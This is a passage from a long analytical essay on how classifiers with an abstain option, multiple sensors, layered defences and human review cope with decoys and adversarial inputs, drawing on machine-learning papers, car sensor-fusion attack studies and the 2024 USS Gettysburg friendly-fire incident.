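A shift of only 0.5 raises the share of undecided decoys to 24 per cent and brings false positives back to 6.7 per cent, the same rate as a single threshold before the shift. Operators might notice the extra abstentions and suspect new decoys. But perfect decoys produce no more abstentions than the ones the defence expected, so operators would not be able to detect them by counting abstentions.

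Chow's rule fails here because it relies on probabilities that the attacker has made inaccurate. The classifier treats an object with a score of 2 as 82 per cent likely to be a threat, but after the shift of 0.5 the true figure is 65 per cent. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for inputs that fall where the classes overlap, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike the training data. A novelty check might catch an odd-looking decoy, but not one with the same readings as a real warhead. If the defence learned that such decoys existed, Chow's rule would make it abstain on real warheads as well.

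The attacker can also send more decoys without changing them. With ten decoys for every threat, the best band moves up and runs from about 1.8 to 2.8. The classifier then labels 11 per cent of threats harmless and leaves another 30 per cent undecided.

### What happens to undecided objects at the deadline?

When time runs out, the system must either act on an undecided object or leave it alone. If it acts, the band from 1 to 2 becomes a single threshold at 1. If it holds back, the band becomes a single threshold at 2. Against decoys that the attacker has shifted up by 0.5, the results are:

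| Rule | Decoys acted on | Threats that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Single threshold at 1.5 | 16% | 7% |
| Abstain between 1 and 2, then act | 31% | 2% |
| Abstain between 1 and 2, then hold back | 7% | 16% |

If both errors are equally harmful, holding back does as well here as the single threshold, but only because the shift has moved the best threshold up to 1.75. Against the original decoys, the two error rates add up to 18 per cent with either default, compared with 13 per cent with the single threshold.

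Chow's rule explains why abstaining can't help at the deadline. If the default is to hold back, abstaining on an object has an expected loss of C_FN × q, the same as classifying it as harmless. If the default is to act, abstaining has the same expected loss as classifying it as a threat. Abstaining therefore never has a lower expected loss than the better of the two classifications. A designer can let the classifier abstain while there is time to learn more, but at the deadline the system should return to the cost-ratio rule.

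A fixed default also makes the attacker's job easier. If the system acts on undecided objects, a decoy needs a score of only 1 instead of 2 to draw a shot. If the system holds back, a disguised threat escapes with any score below 2, instead of having to score below 1.

Sometimes a system can respond safely when its classifier declines to decide. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, suggest that a self-driving car could avoid an uncertain object, come to a controlled stop or ask a human to take over. However, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, note that a car that abstains on a slightly altered speed-limit sign may have no suitable response and need a person to adjust the speed. An interceptor on its last chance to fire has no equivalent of a controlled stop.

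### Is it easier to detect an attack than to resist it?

Tramèr proved that recognising an altered input and abstaining is nearly as hard as classifying it correctly, though many researchers had hoped it would be easier. He counts a detector as robust on an input x at distance ε if it classifies x correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the right answer or abstains. From such a detector, he builds a classifier that always answers and is robust at distance ε/2.

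The classifier first runs the detector and copies its answer if there is one. If the detector abstains, the classifier searches every input within ε/2 of the one it received, picks any that the detector accepts, and copies the detector's answer for it. If an attacker has moved an input x by at most ε/2, the search must find something, because x is within range and the detector accepts it. Whatever the search finds is at most ε/2 from the altered input, and so at most ε from x. The detector never gives a wrong answer within ε of x, so the copied answer is right.

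Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes. If a message repeats each bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits in a group of three but correct only one.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector abstains whenever some input within ε/2 of the one it received would get a different answer. Suppose it accepted a wrong answer for an input at distance ε from x. Every input within ε/2 of the altered one would then get the same wrong answer, including the point halfway back to x. But that point is within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is always right, so the detector can't have accepted the wrong answer. However, the detector's accuracy on ordinary inputs may fall to the classifier's robust accuracy.

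Tramèr turned detectors into classifiers and found that the claims for 12 of 14 published detectors were implausible, as described earlier. One detector for CIFAR-10 had a claimed robust accuracy of 75 per cent against changes with a straight-line distance of up to 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75 per cent robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best one known had 30 per cent. Tramèr attributes most of the implausible claims to tests that used fixed attacks instead of adaptive ones. Another detector, for handwritten digits, was tested with an adaptive attack, but its claimed robustness covered changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker allowed changes that large could replace one digit with another, so the test attack was probably too weak.

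Abstaining still helps, because a detector may withstand changes twice as large as a classifier can. This closely matches proven results on CIFAR-10, where one certified classifier had 39 per cent robust accuracy against changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, and a certified detector had 37 per cent against changes of up to 8/255.

The search through nearby inputs in Tramèr's proof would take far too long for a neural network, so a practical detector might exist without a practical classifier to match. Tramèr doubts this, because a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power, but he acknowledges that nobody knows. The proof also requires a measure of distance in which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The usual measure of a printed patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, doesn't meet this condition, so the proof doesn't apply to patches,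 which are among the easiest attacks to use in the field.

A detector also gets full credit for abstaining on an altered input, even if the attacker wanted the delay that abstaining causes. Close decoys remain a problem because, if a decoy's picture lies within ε of a picture of a real tank on which the detector is robust, the detector must either call the decoy a tank or abstain.

### Networks that learn when to abstain

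The simplest method is to abstain near the boundary between classes. Suppose every ordinary input is at least 0.75ε from the boundary, and the classifier abstains on any input within 0.25ε of the boundary. An attacker who changes an input by less than 0.5ε can't move it into that range, so the classifier still gives the right answer. An attacker who uses the full ε can push an input at most 0.25ε past the boundary, where the classifier still abstains.

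Real inputs are often closer to the boundary than that. Let F(r) be the share of ordinary inputs that a classifier gets wrong or would get wrong after some change of size r. Laidlaw and Feizi prove that a classifier that abstains within a margin m of the boundary misclassifies or abstains on a share F(m) of ordinary inputs. An attacker can force a wrong answer on at most F(ε − m). A wider margin lowers this limit on forced errors but raises the share of ordinary inputs that the classifier gets wrong or abstains on. With m = ε/2, both equal F(ε/2), the same halving as in Tramèr's converse.

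Laidlaw and Feizi also designed a method called CARL, which trains a single network to classify inputs and to decide when to abstain. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, some of their results were:

| Method | Ordinary pictures right | Ordinary pictures undecided | Ordinary pictures wrong | Pictures an attacker can get misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no abstention | 77.1% | 0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
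| Abstain within 4/255 of the boundary | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| Abstain within 8/255 of the boundary | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |
| CARL, moderate setting | 64.4% | 34.3% | 1.3% | 28.2% |
| CARL, cautious setting | 52.8% | 46.5% | 0.8% | 12.1% |

Either method must leave nearly half of ordinary pictures undecided to cut successful attacks from 51 to 12 per cent. CARL is only slightly better than the simple margin by these figures, although it was tested against six kinds of attack and the margin against one. CARL is also much faster, because the margin method must run an attack on every input to estimate how close it is to the boundary.

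*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports how much a network's accuracy improves if it may abstain on only 5 per cent of the pictures it would have classified correctly. When abstention was based on the network's own confidence, accuracy on the attacked pictures it still classified rose from 53.6 to 57.2 per cent. Accuracy would have been 88.8 per cent if abstention had been based on the probability the network gave to the true class, but that probability is unavailable in use because the true class is unknown.

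Pang and colleagues argue that a network should abstain when it is likely to be wrong, whether or not someone has altered the input, and that learning to do so may be easier than learning to classify robustly. They trained an extra output to help the network judge when to abstain. Under a stronger attack, this gave 58.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 57.3 per cent for plain confidence, a gain that only weakly supports their argument. In the same test, CARL reached 51.7 per cent and ATRO, Kato and colleagues' method, reached 36.0 per cent, though Pang and colleagues had re-tuned both methods themselves.

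Kato and colleagues reported a larger improvement. Their method, ATRO, trains the classifier and its rule for abstaining together against attacks, with a fixed penalty for each abstention. When the task was to tell aeroplanes from other pictures, ATRO reduced errors under attack from 32.7 to 16.7 per cent, while abstaining on about 4 per cent of pictures. The network they compared it with abstained about as often but lacked adversarial training, which may explain most of the difference. In another test, on a small non-image dataset with an attack a hundred times larger than the one used in training, ATRO made errors on 55 per cent of inputs and never abstained.

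Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, prove that no choice of undecided region avoids the trade-off between ordinary performance and robustness. Enlarging the region while keeping the boundary between classes fixed worsens ordinary performance and improves robustness, whatever the attack. This follows almost directly from their definitions, which count an abstention as an error on ordinary inputs but not on attacked ones, so the size of the trade-off is more informative than its existence. In the bell-curve example, bringing false positives from the shifted decoys back down to 2.3 per cent requires widening the undecided band so that it runs from 0.5 to 2.5. The classifier then leaves 30 per cent of ordinary decoys and threats undecided, up from 14 per cent.

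### When the attacker wants an abstention

If abstaining on altered inputs isn't penalized, a network can score well by abstaining far too easily. Chen and colleagues found this in CCAT, which trains a network to be less confident about altered inputs. CCAT abstained on under 2 per cent of ordinary handwritten digits. When abstentions on altered digits counted as successes, it had 75.5 per cent robust accuracy against changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. But an attacker could make it abstain on 99.3 per cent of digits without changing any pixel by more than 0.02.

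Chen and colleagues therefore charge for abstentions that an attacker causes. The charge is highest for the smallest changes and never rises as the change gets larger, because they reason that a system should classify a slightly altered input correctly but may have no better option than abstaining on a heavily altered one. Their own method, CPR, starts with an adversarially trained network and abstains if a short search finds a nearby input with a different answer. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, the average loss per picture, where 1 is the worst possible, was:

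| Method | Charge only for abstaining on unaltered pictures | Also charge for abstentions caused by changes of up to 5% of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| CCAT | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial training (TRADES) with a confidence threshold | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| CPR, starting from the same kind of training | 0.43 | 0.43 |

CCAT's loss rises from moderate to the worst possible when tiny changes count. These changes are under half a brightness step, too small for an ordinary image file to store, so the table tests a principle more than a practical attack. CPR does better, but an attacker can still defeat it on 43 per cent of pictures. If the attacker can make changes twice as large, CPR's loss rises to 0.78, compared with 0.85 for the confidence threshold. CPR's search also takes ten steps per picture, which uses up time before a deadline.

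A penalty for abstaining that shrinks as the attacker's change to the input grows doesn't suit missile defence. A heavily disguised warhead does as much damage as a lightly disguised one, so failing to classify either in time is equally harmful. If every abstention an attacker causes counts as a full error, Chen and colleagues' measure becomes ordinary robust error, which an option to abstain can't improve.

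An attacker may also find it easier to cause abstentions than false positives. In the bell-curve example, a hundred decoys with an average score of 1.5 would leave about 38 objects undecided, and a precise sensor that can measure only three objects would resolve few of them. Recent theoretical work tries to limit the number of abstentions. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) considers a sequence of inputs chosen by an adversary and seeks an upper limit on abstentions while allowing no misclassifications. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) continues the search for upper and lower bounds. With a reliable limit, a designer could work out in advance how much sensor time to reserve for undecided objects. But if the attacker can build decoys that match real warheads in every reading, a classifier that must never be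 wrong has to abstain on every decoy and every warhead.

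## Do more sensors, layers and staged responses help?

A decoy that matches a real warhead on one sensor may still look wrong to another, so a designer can add sensors instead of improving the classifier. If two sensors make independent errors, their evidence adds up. With bell-curve scores, each reading adds evidence of k²/2 on average, where k is that sensor's separation (k factor), so the squares of the separations add too:

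joint separation = √(k₁² + k₂²).

Weiner and Rocklin use this formula to find the pairs of sensors that would give a missile defence the same leakage. Two sensors, each with a separation of 2, have a joint separation of 2.83. With leakage held at 10 per cent, using both sensors instead of one cuts false alarms from about 24 per cent to 6 per cent. The gain is smaller if the sensors tend to err together. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the joint separation is only 2.31 and false alarms fall only to 15 per cent.

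### When a decoy fools one sensor

If the attacker builds decoys that match threats perfectly on the second sensor, and the system still gives both readings equal weight, that sensor moves every decoy's total halfway towards a threat's. False alarms rise to about 45 per cent, so the system would perform better with the second sensor switched off.

The damage depends on how the system combines the readings. In this table, each rule has a threshold that lets 10 per cent of undisguised threats through:

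| Rule for acting | Ordinary decoys acted on | Decoys that fool the second sensor | Missed threats, if disguised from the second sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sensor alone | 24% | 24% | 10% |
| Both readings, equal weight | 6% | 45% | 55% |
| Both readings, first counts double | 8% | 31% | 35% |
| Act only if both sensors report a threat | 13% | 34% | 66% |
| Act if either sensor reports a threat | 12% | 70% | 30% |

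Equal weighting is best against ordinary decoys, but it does badly once the attacker can fool one sensor. Giving the first sensor double weight is only two percentage points worse against ordinary decoys and limits the damage if the attacker fools the second. But if the attacker fools the first, false alarms rise to 65 per cent. The weights should therefore reflect how hard each sensor is to deceive as well as how accurate it is, but training on ordinary data sets them by accuracy alone.

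### Attacks on cars with several sensors

Most public experiments on this problem involve cars, which often combine cameras with radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) found that adding a camera gave good protection against crude attacks, which inject false lidar points without regard to the camera's view. These attacks succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time against some algorithms. But attacks whose false points were consistent with the camera's view compromised all eight algorithms tested, some of which used lidar alone.

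An attacker may need to deceive only one sensor. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, attacked six networks that combine cameras with lidar, using printed patterns that affect only the camera. They chose the camera because it is cheap to attack, although it contributes less than lidar to locating objects. A pattern on the target object reduced the average detection score from 0.728 to 0.156. Against two of the networks, a pattern on the road or another background surface could hide nearby objects, and it cut a standard measure of detection accuracy from 0.824 to 0.353.

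Which sensor is the weak one depends on the network. Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvMTO*, digitally inserted an altered traffic cone into recorded street scenes. They changed its appearance and shape, then tested what happened when the camera, the lidar or both received the altered version. The average scores for detecting the cone were:

| Sensor deceived | BEVFusion network | DeepInteraction network |
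|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Camera | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Lidar | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.18 | 0.02 |

Attacking the camera almost completely hid the cone from DeepInteraction but had little effect on BEVFusion. Cheng and colleagues had also tested DeepInteraction and found that an ordinary patch on the road did not disrupt it. A tester who tried only that patch could have concluded that DeepInteraction was safe from camera attacks.

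Cui and colleagues also attacked a camera-only network that uses information from earlier frames. The network missed the altered cone in 86 per cent of cases when the earlier frames also showed the altered cone, and in 71 per cent when they showed a normal one, so normal earlier frames helped only a little. The attacker in these simulations had full knowledge of each network, and Cui and colleagues have not yet tested a manufactured cone with real sensors.

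Crude interference with one sensor can degrade a system that combines several. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five networks that combine a camera with radar. Strongly blurring the front camera's pictures cut the accuracy of both object detectors by about 25 per cent and increased the average error of one network that estimates distances about fivefold. Attacks on the radar did much less harm. Removing 70 per cent of the radar points cut the detectors' accuracy by about 3 per cent.

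The small effect of the radar attacks is less reassuring than it looks. Zhou and colleagues explain that such detectors commonly use the camera to propose objects and then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. This limits the damage from bad radar data, but it also means that radar can't reveal an object the camera has missed. Under most of the strong camera attacks, both detectors' scores levelled off about a quarter below normal. The attacks targeted only the front camera, so the remaining score may have come largely from other cameras, with radar helping very little to detect objects in the front view.

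An attacker can also try to deceive every sensor at once. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) describes a 3D-printed object meant to escape detection by both sensors. The researchers tested the attack on lidar with a real vehicle on a road, but they lost access to the vehicle and tested both sensors together only in a miniature laboratory scene. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on lidar, describes a later object that deceived lidar, camera and radar on a real test vehicle with a high success rate.

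Evidence for phantoms that appear in several sensors at once is weaker. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, added matching false objects to the camera and lidar data of 400 recorded scenes, and the detector accepted 342 of them (85.5 per cent). But they copied the objects from real cars and pedestrians in other scenes, so a detector working as intended should accept most of them. They also edited the data directly instead of using physical equipment, so the result shows what would happen if an attacker could produce perfectly matched signals, but not whether anyone can do so beside a moving car.

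### Can sensors check one another?

If a decoy fools only one sensor, the two readings should disagree, which the system could treat as a warning. This works less well with poor sensors, because they disagree so often by chance that a deception is hard to notice. Suppose the system raises a warning when two readings differ by more than they do for 95 per cent of ordinary objects. If each sensor has a separation of 2, the check catches only 29 per cent of decoys that match a threat on one sensor. If each has a separation of 4, it catches 81 per cent.

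A warning also doesn't show which sensor is wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing each reading with a prediction from earlier frames, then giving less weight to the sensor that doesn't match. They have not tested the idea, and an attacker who deceives a sensor from the start could corrupt the prediction too.

With three or more sensors, a system can check whether one disagrees with the rest. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) trains an extra network to find the inconsistent sensor and passes on data only from those that agree. This defence assumes that the attacker controls only one sensor. If the attacker fools two out of three in a consistent way, the unaffected sensor becomes the one that disagrees.

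Sensors can disagree even when there is no attack. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), a team used mirrors to make a car's lidar detect vehicles that weren't there. They added a thermal camera, which showed that the supposed vehicle was no warmer than its surroundings. But they warn that a simple consistency check could discard a real obstacle that lidar detects in the dark and an ordinary camera misses. An attacker could exploit such a check by hiding a real obstacle from one sensor.

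Sensors that measure different physical properties can still share a weakness. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) proposes comparing radio messages from other vehicles with readings from a car's own sensors. The comparison fails if an attacker can falsify both, so the paper recommends sensors that an attacker would have to compromise in different ways, or hardware that can verify that nobody has tampered with a sensor's output. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) considers malicious software inside the lidar that could keep producing plausible readings. It recommends protecting the sensor's software first and using comparisons between sensors only as a secondary defence.

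### Two layers and one disguise

Each added layer gives the system another chance to catch threats that earlier layers missed. If two layers each let through 10 per cent of threats and their errors are independent, only 1 per cent get past both. But if a single disguise defeats both layers in 5 per cent of cases and their other errors are independent, about 5.3 per cent get past both, even though each layer tested alone still lets through 10 per cent. A third layer with the same weakness would reduce this only to 5.0 per cent, whereas three independent layers would let through 0.1 per cent.

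To measure the failures the layers share, a tester must send the same disguised threats through both. Layers that rely on different physics are more likely to fail separately, for example when one operates in space and the other in the atmosphere.

Several interceptors can also fail for the same reason. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Shielded from Oversight appendix 8* (2016), notes that a component may fail in every interceptor, and that countermeasures may confuse the whole defence. In the earlier example, four independent shots, each with a 70 per cent chance of success, destroyed a warhead 99 per cent of the time. If each shot's overall success rate stays at 70 per cent but a shared fault makes all four fail in a tenth of attacks, they destroy the warhead 90 per cent of the time.

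Sharing data between layers can help or hurt. In Weiner and Rocklin's two-layer model, the first layer can pass on all its measurements, only those of objects it classified as warheads, or none. Without sharing, both layers need fairly good sensors to keep overall leakage at 1 per cent. With sharing, a very good first sensor can make up for an almost useless second one, provided both layers detect every object. Passing on only the measurements of apparent warheads works nearly as well as passing on everything and requires less communication.

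Weiner and Rocklin's comparison doesn't cover a disguise that fools the first sensor but not the second. If the second layer gives both sensors' readings equal weight, it could miss 55 per cent of disguised warheads, as in the earlier table, instead of the 10 per cent it would miss using its own sensor alone. Passing on only the measurements of objects that looked like warheads reduces this risk, because the second layer then examines everything the first layer rejected without using the first layer's readings.

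### Reversible steps first

A system can also respond in stages, starting with a step it can undo. It might track an aircraft and warn its crew before firing, slow a car before braking hard, or isolate a suspicious program before deleting it. The cost-ratio rule gives each step its own threshold, lower for a mild, reversible step than for a harmful, irreversible one.

Suppose a system's first sensor has a separation of 2, and the system takes a reversible step whenever the score is above a threshold that 98 per cent of threats would exceed. About 52 per cent of harmless objects will also trigger that step. If the system then takes an equally good, independent reading before it acts irreversibly, it can keep leakage near 10 per cent while acting on about 6 per cent of harmless objects. Without time for the second reading, it would act on 24 per cent of them at the same leakage.

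The first step can also allow more time for the decision. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 120 km/h detected a dark shape 300 metres ahead, but its radar could check the shape only from 100 metres. An emergency stop from that speed takes about 70 metres on a dry road, so a car that did not slow down would have less than a second to act on the radar reading. If it braked gently from 300 metres, at 2 metres per second squared, it would come within radar range at a little over 60 km/h. It would then need only about 20 metres to stop, leaving about four and a half seconds to decide. If the road was clear, the car would have lost about two seconds, plus the time it took to regain speed.

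A staged response protects against look-alike inputs only if its first step is nearly harmless. An attacker who wants to hold up traffic succeeds if phantom objects repeatedly make cars slow down, even if no car brakes hard. Disconnecting a hospital computer from the network for ten minutes may do serious harm, even though an operator can reconnect it.

### Fire, observe, fire again

An interceptor launch is irreversible, but a defence can fire in stages, shooting again only if the target survives. The table compares three ways of using up to four interceptors per object, assuming each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of success. The last column also assumes that the defence mistakes one miss in ten for a hit.

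| Firing pattern | Interceptors used per object, on average | Objects that 44 interceptors could cover | Chance of destroying the object | Same chance with imperfect observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four at once | 4.0 | 11 | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Two, then two more if needed | 2.2 | 20 | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| One at a time, up to four | 1.4 | 31 | 99.2% | 95.4% |

Firing interceptors one at a time also wastes fewer of them on decoys, but the defence must then recognise when it has missed. When it observes the results imperfectly, 4.6 per cent of the warheads it fires at survive, nearly six times as many as when it fires all four interceptors at once. Firing in pairs still avoids most of that waste and is less sensitive to mistakes.

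The first shot can also make the next decision harder. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that debris from one interceptor, or signals from its steering thrusters, may confuse the sensors of another. An attacker might design a warhead's outer covering to break up in a way that looks like a successful hit.

Time limits how many rounds a defence can fire. If an interceptor takes eight minutes to reach its target and checking the result takes two, two rounds need 18 minutes and three need 28. A defence with 20 minutes can fire two rounds only if it fires the first within two minutes. If classification takes longer, it must fire all its interceptors at once. The two-interceptor test of March 2019 used that approach. SOFREP's *US mainland missile defense system successfully intercepts intercontinental ballistic missile in test* quotes General Samuel Greaves, then head of the Missile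 Defense Agency, as calling the result evidence for "the practicable use of the salvo doctrine".

A defence that attacks missiles while their engines are still burning has even less time. The National Research Council's *Making Sense of Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012) explains that such a system must determine whether a launch is hostile and where the missile is going before it sends an interceptor. That leaves little or no time for a warning, a second look or another shot. Firing so early would avoid decoys that the missile has not yet released, but a false positive could destroy a rocket carrying a satellite.

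## Does a human check before the action help?

A person who must approve each shot is one more layer of defence, and helps only if that person's errors differ from the classifier's. Suppose a classifier has labelled some objects as threats, and half of them are decoys. A person then reviews each object before the system fires. The approval rates here are invented for illustration:

| Check | Threats approved | Decoys approved | Share of shots aimed at a real threat |
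|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Person with separate evidence | 95% | 20% | 83% |
| Same person, but accepts the classifier's answer without looking half the time | 98% | 60% | 62% |
| Person who sees only a picture in which decoys and threats look the same | 95% | 95% | 50% |

In the last row, the check makes things slightly worse. The person rejects 5 per cent of the real threats, and the remaining shots are no more likely to be aimed at a real threat than they were without the check.

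The third row shows the effect of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer. When decoys are rare, this habit can look like good judgement. If 99 per cent of the classifier's positives are real, a person who approves everything is right 99 per cent of the time, while the careful checker in the second row is right only about 95 per cent. When half the positives are decoys, the careful checker is right 88 per cent of the time and the person who approves everything only 50 per cent. An organisation that scores its operators on ordinary days could train them to stop checking.

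A person looking at the same image as the classifier can still add evidence if the deception exploits a flaw in the classifier rather than a lack of detail in the image. For example, a driver can still recognize a stop sign with tape on it. But wooden rocket launchers in Ukraine misled people watching drone video because the video didn't show enough detail to distinguish them from real ones.

### A glimpse of 63 milliseconds

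People may be less resistant to perturbations when they see an image only briefly. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this on 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. Each picture appeared for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, followed by a rapid series of random patterns that cut off further processing. Participants then had more than two seconds to press one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog", so the experiment limited viewing time much more than thinking time.

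Elsayed and colleagues designed the perturbations to fool ten neural networks at once. To each network they first added a layer that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does. Each pixel could change by up to 32 brightness steps out of 255, four times the limit in the CIFAR-10 tests described earlier. The changes were visible, but a person with unlimited time would generally still have named the original animal or vegetable.

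Visible changes might reduce accuracy just by making a picture messier. To control for that, the researchers also showed pictures to which they had added the same perturbation upside down. The upright perturbations fooled two networks not used to design them between 57 and 89 per cent of the time, depending on the pictures and the condition. The flipped ones changed those networks' answers on fewer than 1.5 per cent of pictures.

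People were significantly less accurate on the attacked pictures than on the originals. They were also less accurate than on the flipped versions, though for spiders and snakes that difference was only borderline. The number of participants who did worse on attacked pictures was:

| Pictures | Participants | Worse than on originals | Worse than on flipped versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 |
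| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

About two-thirds of the participants did worse on the attacked pictures than on the flipped ones. If the direction of the perturbation made no difference, about half should have. The effect is real but much weaker than the effect on the networks.

Another part of the experiment is more relevant to decoys. Participants saw a picture that belonged to neither class, such as an aeroplane in a session on cats and dogs, with a perturbation that pushed networks towards one of the two answers. In all three groups of pictures, people chose that answer more often than chance. They had no "neither" button, so the result doesn't show that they would have mistaken an aeroplane for a dog if they could have abstained.

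The bias was clear in the quickest answers but not significant in the slowest. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people answered faster when the perturbation had made them more confident. If so, an operator's quick, confident answer is poor evidence that the operator is right.

These results apply much more to a sentry who glimpses something than to a drone operator who watches a vehicle for ten seconds. The evidence that the effect disappears with longer viewing is weaker, because it comes largely from the researchers' own judgement of the pictures and an email survey of 13 participants. They also show one picture of a cat, not used in the experiment, that looks more like a dog after the perturbation even when viewed for a long time. The cat already resembled a dog, and an attacker could also start with an ambiguous object.

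### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

A crew can misidentify a target even when it has more than a glimpse and there is no decoy. In the Red Sea on the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. One missile destroyed a jet just after its two crew ejected, and the other passed one or two plane lengths behind a second jet. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, people on the cruiser had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile, like those Yemen's Houthi forces had fired at the ships that night.

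The cruiser had two main electronic ways to recognise a friendly aircraft. Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) sends a coded radio query, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically. Link 16 is a data network on which ships and aircraft share their positions and identities. Both had been failing for weeks, and Link 16 had gone down for about three hours that evening. The sailors on duty did not know that the IFF system wasn't working. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before firing the missiles.

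Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and that the crew had tagged the two jets as "unknown". Both launches came between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. universal time, so anyone who doubted the first had about a minute at most to prevent the second. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer monitoring the battle for the strike group did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

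Navy investigators put most of the blame on the cruiser's captain. They found that he had lost awareness of the situation, that his team couldn't help him regain it, and that his decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. They also faulted the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology and not voicing concerns. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three causes: too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and poor cohesion across the group. The cruiser, the Gettysburg, had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the other ships.

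That summary doesn't mention the faulty equipment. But a senior officer told TWZ that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million on fixing deficiencies in Aegis, the combat system on the Gettysburg and many other warships. Another said the IFF problem was not confined to cruisers. Better training might have helped the crew notice the faults, but it would not have removed them for later crews.

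Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gives a more detailed but unofficial account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, written before the Navy released its findings. By his account, at least one operator on the cruiser had received a valid IFF reply from the jet before the helicopter landing interrupted the radar picture. Another had recognised the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report it, but the report got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier announced over the air defence radio that the jet was friendly, but not insistently enough for anyone to act on it.

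If Eyer is right, people had separate evidence that would have prevented the mistake, but it never reached the captain in a form he noticed. A crew member speaking to him might have gotten his attention when the button didn't. The official phrase "forceful backup" seems to refer to the same problem.

Other mistaken shots also happened without a deliberate decoy. In 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. Studies of that decision have focused on stress, and witnesses' memories did not match the data the ship's system had recorded. A person can evidently misread a display even when it isn't misleading. In March 2026, a Kuwaiti fighter mistakenly shot down three American F-15s with three missiles, according to early findings that the Wall Street Journal reported and the Greek news site Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15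 των ΗΠΑ* relayed. Reuters could not verify the report. If it is correct, the three shots probably came from one mistaken belief, because three independent errors would be very unlikely.

### What does a missing reply prove?

The Gettysburg case is an unusual example of automation bias, because the crew seem to have trusted a missing reply. A correct IFF reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is good evidence that it isn't friendly only if the system rarely fails to register replies from friendly aircraft.

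Suppose one contact in ten is a missile, and missiles never reply. If the system misses 2 per cent of friendly replies, a silent contact is 85 per cent likely to be a missile. If a fault makes the system miss 40 per cent of friendly replies, a silent contact is only 22 per cent likely to be one. A crew that doesn't know about the fault will still use the 85 per cent figure.

A second system can make the crew even more certain without making them any more likely to be right. If Link 16 also shows no friendly aircraft, and the crew assume that it misses them 2 per cent of the time and fails independently of IFF, they will put the chance of a missile above 99 per cent. But if a single fault blocks both systems, the chance is still 22 per cent. Eyer claims that both kinds of message were getting stuck in the same computer program on the Gettysburg.

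A 22 per cent chance of a missile could still justify firing, since a missile can kill far more people on a ship than a fighter carries. But a chance that low gives the crew a much stronger reason to spend a few seconds on a radio call first.

The rules in force may have left little room for such doubts. Eyer writes that ships under attack had to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". Under that rule, a contact that the crew can't identify counts as a threat, so a broken IFF system turns friendly aircraft into targets. Recent attacks had also made the crew more likely to expect a missile. The ships had fought off drones and cruise missiles within the previous hour, and the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. An enemy that has fired enough real missiles may therefore get a crew to fire on a harmless object without using decoys.

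### A right to object or a duty to approve?

Eyer describes the strike group's chain of command as "command by negation", in which the cruiser acts on its own judgement unless a superior stops it. Under this arrangement, a superior who is distracted, unsure or cut off has in effect agreed to the action. The alternative is to forbid firing until a superior approves.

Suppose a supervisor recognises 80 per cent of mistaken shots as mistakes and 95 per cent of proper shots as proper, but can answer in time only half the time. The outcomes are:

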